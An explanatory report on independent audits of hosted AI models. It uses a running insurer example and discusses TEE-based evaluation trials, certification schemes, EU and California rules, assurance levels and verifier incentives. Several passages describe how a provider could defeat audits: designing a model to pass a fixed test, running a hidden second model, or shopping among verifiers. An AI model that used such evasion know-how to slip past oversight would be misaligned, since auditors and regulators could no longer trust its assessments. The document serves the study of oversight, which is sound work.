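4. Each side reviews the other's code, and the TEE runs it only if both approve.
5. The TEE releases the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

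Code can be a trade secret too, so the framework lets each side hide parts of it. Software in the TEE checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code won't leak the prompts. However, hidden code could still compute the wrong answer using only approved functions.

The trial fell short of this design. Some of Google's code was too hard to convert to open functions, so AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all of the code. Google also ran the cloud service and signed and verified the attestation reports. Trask and colleagues say that defeating a TEE's protection would require the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer to collude. This is less reassuring to an evaluator when the cloud provider also owns the model. The trial shows that such an evaluation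 is practical, but not that the evaluator could have done it without trusting Google.

Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computation. They are also considering larger models for later work, which would need many protected machines working together.

### Who can make the provider agree

Every method that gave strong evidence about a closed model needed the provider's cooperation. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern across 120 studies of security in hosted language models, including 50 defences. Customers could use six of the 20 defences against the provider without its help: five that alter prompts to hide sensitive words, and Model Equality Testing. They could not adopt any of the ten cryptographic or hardware defences (eight private-inference protocols, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and zkLLM) alone.

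Researchers have also done little work on what customers pay for. In the review, 16 studies (13.3%) dealt with service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability, while 44.2% dealt with whether models follow their rules despite attempts to subvert them by users or through outside content. The true imbalance may be larger, because the review included only a representative sample of those studies but tried to cover the neglected topics fully. None of the seven groups of standards and regulations it examined requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request or how many tokens they paid for.

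Someone must therefore be able to require the provider's cooperation. The insurer's regulator may have that power, and a large corporate customer can include a right to audit in its contract. The person with the burst pipe has no such power, and neither does a small firm that buys a hosted model on standard terms.

Some providers cooperate voluntarily, as in the Google trial and with Anthropic's embedded evaluators. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. But a provider that volunteers can choose the auditor, the timing and the questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and set their extent. NPR reported that no such laws existed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments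 could also require audits when they buy AI systems. Any audit requirement would have to specify the kind of access and the time allowed, because a provider could otherwise comply with a few days of black-box testing.

### Questions the protocol leaves out

Confidentiality can also make an audit too narrow. Suppose the insurer and its regulator agree on a protocol that reveals only the model's accuracy on 1,000 secret claims, which is 94%. The regulator doesn't learn that 20 of the 80 denials were wrong, or that most of those 20 involved burst pipes. It could get error rates by type of claim only if it thought to ask for them and the insurer approved new code to compute them.

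The proofs in Scaramuzza and colleagues' framework cover only "well-defined computational statements", which leaves out fairness to customers until somebody chooses a measure of it. A fixed test also helps a provider that wants to cheat, because the provider can design a model to pass it. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions software, which behaved differently under test conditions. A proof that the cars had passed the official test would have been correct, even though they polluted more on the road.

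Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected. This is hard if both sides must approve every program in advance. One solution is to let a few auditors explore the records on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, then use a private protocol for the questions they want to repeat. At the insurer, they might read the wrongly denied claims, notice that many involve burst pipes, and add the error rate for burst-pipe claims to the monthly test. If the insurer refuses to approve a question, the auditors should report the refusal, even if they can't reveal the details.

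## Certificates and the bodies that issue them

The customer with the burst pipe probably won't see the report from the adjusters who reread wrongly denied claims. At most, the insurer might display a certificate on its website. The value of that certificate depends on the fifth premise, that the examiner is competent, had enough access and is independent of the provider. It also depends on whether the examiner looked at the company, a product or one particular model.

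### A company, a product or a model version

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for building and running AI. To certify the insurer, an auditor might check that someone has to approve each new model and that staff keep records of complaints. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. Neither standard sets a minimum accuracy for a claims model.

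A product certificate covers a finished application, including the software and data around the model. A certificate for a named model version would cover one set of weights and could identify them by including the insurer's commitment c.

| What the body examined | What the customer learns | What the insurer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | The insurer has procedures for testing models and handling complaints | The model, as often as it likes, if it follows the procedures |
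| Product or application | The claims system met stated requirements when the body examined it | Whatever the terms of the certificate permit |
| Named model version | The weights behind c met a stated standard | The cut-off and other settings, unless the certificate fixes them |

Only the last certificate identifies the model the examiner tested. Even then, the customer needs further evidence, such as hardware attestation, to know that this model produced the denial.

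The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and certifies companies, already offers certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that BSI added in October 2026. One tests a finished language-model application, such as a chatbot, together with its prompts, data sources and guardrails. The tests can measure whether answers are correct, relevant or toxic, and the client receives an independent evaluation of the results. A firm that builds a product on a hosted model could use this scheme to find out how well the whole product works.

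Another scheme assesses how a company manages the risks of one product, model or module, and leads to a certificate and a BSI mark. Customers could easily mistake the mark for evidence that the model is accurate. The insurer could follow correct procedure by listing wrongful denials as a risk, appointing someone to monitor them and reviewing the figures every month, while a quarter of its denials remained wrong.

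The remaining scheme is for makers of high-risk biometric systems, which need an outside assessment under EU law.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For some systems, the assessment must come from a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products against EU law. But for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, providers assess their own systems. The main exception is biometrics, such as identifying people remotely or recognising their emotions.

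Biometric Update reports that BSI's biometric assessment follows the Act's procedure, which covers the technical documentation, the provider's quality management and, where relevant, the model's capabilities and datasets. But BSI is still seeking designation as a notified body, which would give its certificates legal effect, so for now its service only helps companies prepare. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredited the German testing company DEKRA in March 2026 to assess the same kinds of system. This accreditation supports DEKRA's claim to competence, but DEKRA has not announced a designation either.

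Requirements for systems on the high-risk list now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

None of this would help the customer much. The list, as the EU adopted it in 2024, includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not decisions on household claims. So the insurer's model probably falls outside the high-risk rules, and even a health insurer could normally assess its own pricing model.

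### California's rules for auditors

California has started by regulating the auditors. One of two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 covers independent verification organisations, AI auditors that the state has designated as experts in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency must write the criteria for designation and consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The state can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as misrepresentation, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

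The scheme is voluntary, and the law states explicitly that no developer has to hire a verification organisation. A developer that does may gain some protection in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the meaning of this phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

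The other law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, creates a public registry. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor may not:

- have a financial or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although ordinary audit fees are allowed;
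- audit its own work;
- assign someone who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months.

Individual auditors also may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward, but the final law dropped this, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company next year still has a reason to please it.

The audit report must describe anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. If the insurer refused to let auditors count wrong denials by type of claim, the refusal should appear there. The law requires the auditor to give this report to the audited company but doesn't require either of them to publish it, so the customer may never learn about the refusal.

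On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 1 May 2027 for the verification criteria and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the registry. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the laws should go further.

Their 85-page report came out on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the report proposes that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state would license the auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning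 evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer choose who examines them. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) says one aim is to ensure that audits are not "regulatory theater".

California's legislature would have to pass laws to put many of these recommendations into effect. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December. According to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January, and AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or act under his existing powers.

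The proposals cover only catastrophic risk. California law defines this as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. Wrongly denied insurance claims are far outside that definition. The report argues that licensed auditors would later make it easier to examine models for other harms. This is plausible, but testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks requires different skills from judging whether an insurance policy covers a burst pipe.

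### Pledges and bank guidance

The companies that signed the White House document in September agreed to work with an outside evaluator and promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the plans for outside evaluators left open who would pay them, how much access they would get and who they would report to.

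Illinois plans annual audits from 2028. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance on model risk gives bank supervisors a basis for questioning how a bank checks its models, but it excludes generative AI and doesn't provide borrowers with a certificate.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can issue similar-looking reports after very different amounts of work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would let readers tell such reports apart.

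| Level | Time and access | Main evidence | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, some internal information | The auditor's own tests, documents and a few interviews | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, logs, incident records and staff in several departments | Reruns of internal tests, and checks that the deployed model matches the audited one | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
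| AAL-3, high | Several years; weights, training data and authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring and review of major decisions as they happen | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full access for several independent teams | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Nobody has invented an unknown way around the checks | Several million dollars a year |

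The levels grade confidence, not safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

At the insurer, an AAL-1 auditor might run 1,000 fresh claims through the model and accept the company's word that the same model decides real claims. An AAL-2 auditor would check this and repeat some of the internal tests, which could uncover the 60 awkward claims that staff had dropped from the test set. An AAL-2 audit probably wouldn't uncover a careful, long-running fraud, such as a second model running on servers nobody had mentioned. Finding those servers would take at least AAL-3, at which auditors account for all the company's computing.

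Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and in standard methods. They were much less sure about the higher levels, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

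Evaluators' access to models varied in autumn 2026. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra, well short of the few weeks typical of AAL-1. Anthropic promised its embedded evaluators employee-like access, which would go beyond AAL-1 and might meet much of AAL-2. The level also depends on the auditor's independence. AAL-2 auditors must disclose their terms of engagement and avoid depending on one client for their income, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must provide the money.

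Cost will limit who can use the higher levels. If an annual AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, an insurer that decides 1,000 claims a day would pay about $2.74 per claim. The insurer's model is much simpler than a frontier language model, so a comparable audit should cost less. Small companies will still struggle to pay for months of expert work.

### When the model changes

A certificate needs an end date and a list of changes that would end it sooner. Certificates for management systems usually last three years, with a shorter check each year. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits certificates for systems on its high-risk list to four years and requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

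Fixed periods of that length suit procedures better than models. If a developer replaced its model every 69 days, about the interval between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 5.2, a one-year certificate for a single version would apply to the current model for only about a fifth of the year, even if the certifier issued it on release day.

Brundage and colleagues propose examining each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would look at governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. A material change to any of them would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it.

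The hard part is deciding which changes are material. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but AI auditors have not agreed on any. If every small change triggers a review, the provider either stops fixing faults or stops reporting the fixes. If the threshold is too high, a provider can pass off a new model as a minor update. Even a short instruction can matter, as Anthropic found with the word limit for its coding agent.

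American medical-device regulation offers a partial solution. When a company asks the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a device that uses AI, it can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, but it has to apply for most other significant changes. The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that keep learning after they go on sale, if the provider documented the changes in advance.

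The insurer's plan might allow it to retrain the model every January on the previous year's claims. The insurer would publish a commitment to the new weights, and then the auditor would draw 3,700 fresh claims. A score of at least 94% would support "at least 92%" with 95% confidence. If the score were lower, the old model would stay in service. Replacing the model with a different type, or using it for car insurance, would be outside the plan and require a new examination.

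The test has to use a fixed standard. If the plan instead allowed each version to score up to one percentage point below the previous one, accuracy could fall from 94% to 89% after five updates that all followed the plan. The plan should also set a limit on wrong denials, since a new version could make more mistakes on burst pipes while keeping the same overall accuracy.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

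Governments could examine AI systems themselves, but many lack the staff, and rules that specify particular tests soon go out of date. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a different arrangement in 2023. The non-profit Fathom, under its chief executive Andrew Freedman, has proposed a similar one. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, summarises the idea in three steps:

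1. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes.
2. It licenses private organisations to verify that developers meet them, and can withdraw a licence if the outcomes fall short.
3. Developers that choose to take part must get certified by a licensed verifier, and in return receive partial protection from liability.

Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would work out how to measure it. Freedman argues that this separation could protect the facts from political pressure. Verifiers would compete for clients, which should give them a reason to develop better and cheaper tests.

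Scholl doubts that it would, and notes that strong evidence for the safety of vaccines has not kept them out of politics. His main objection is about money. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient one. Government recognition didn't prevent this, because an agency lost business immediately if it was strict, while any punishment for being lenient came years later and never threatened its survival.

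A simple calculation shows how large the punishment would have to be. Let f be the annual fee from a client, T the number of years of business the verifier would lose by refusing a certificate, p the chance of punishment for a wrongly granted one, and L the penalty. If the verifier cares only about money and has no costs, refusing pays only when

L > fT / p

With a fee of $1 million, five years of lost business and a 2% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million. Scholl notes that accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. A fine that small would not deter the verifier in this example, even if punishment were certain.

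Competition also lets a developer try several verifiers until one passes it. Suppose five verifiers each have a 20% chance of passing a developer that ought to fail. If their decisions are independent and the developer tries all five, the chance that at least one passes it is 67%. A public record of every audit, including unfinished ones, would expose this practice, but California's laws don't require such a record.

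SB 813 prohibits paying a verifier according to its findings. This removes the most direct incentive for favorable findings but leaves T unchanged, since a developer can still hire a different verifier next year. Brundage and colleagues raise the same concern and call for research into payment models that don't leave auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", like the American board that inspects the auditors of public companies. It would raise p by rechecking audits and could withdraw accreditation.

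California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers. If it did, T would shrink to almost nothing, because a strict verifier would get as much work as a lenient one. Hadfield was one of those experts, and Freedman praised their report as a detailed roadmap for independent oversight. Scholl had anticipated this reply, and argues that random assignment would remove the competition that was supposed to improve the tests.

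The state could avoid that by rechecking a sample of each verifier's work and assigning more audits to those whose findings held up. This would be practical for a claims model, which makes errors every day that senior adjusters can find. It would be much harder for catastrophic risks, because careless and careful verifiers alike could go years without a disaster. Scholl's objection is therefore strongest for the risks that California's proposals address.

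He also argues that AI customers won't demand verification as strict as a building's buyer demands for fire safety, because much of the harm would fall on other people. The insurer is such a customer, since it chooses the model but the people it insures suffer the wrongful denials.

### Disputes over money, access and independence

By autumn 2026, evaluators were describing these pressures from experience. In October, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, had heard the same thing, and in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* she asks what evaluators avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. METR's plan to fund its own work at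 Anthropic wouldn't remove this pressure, because METR would still need access.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also compares the field to bond ratings and wants companies and governments to pay evaluators through a common pool. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would stop a company from threatening an evaluator's income, as long as the company didn't control the pool's spending.

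Some rules from financial auditing are hard to apply while the field is so small. Auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A specialist whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get 16.7% from each, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold. They also note that many people qualified to audit these companies own shares in them. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they own in it.

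In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluation. They want evaluators to have full editorial control over their findings and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also suggest that each company admit several evaluation groups and give them all the same access as the company's own safety staff. Having several groups would make it harder for a company to punish one for an unwelcome finding, since the others could report the same problem.

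Access also depends on what employees feel free to say. That autumn, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. But if employees believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, staff interviews will produce less evidence, whatever access the contract grants.

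Making audits compulsory would stop companies from refusing them, and Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that companies that commission an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes.
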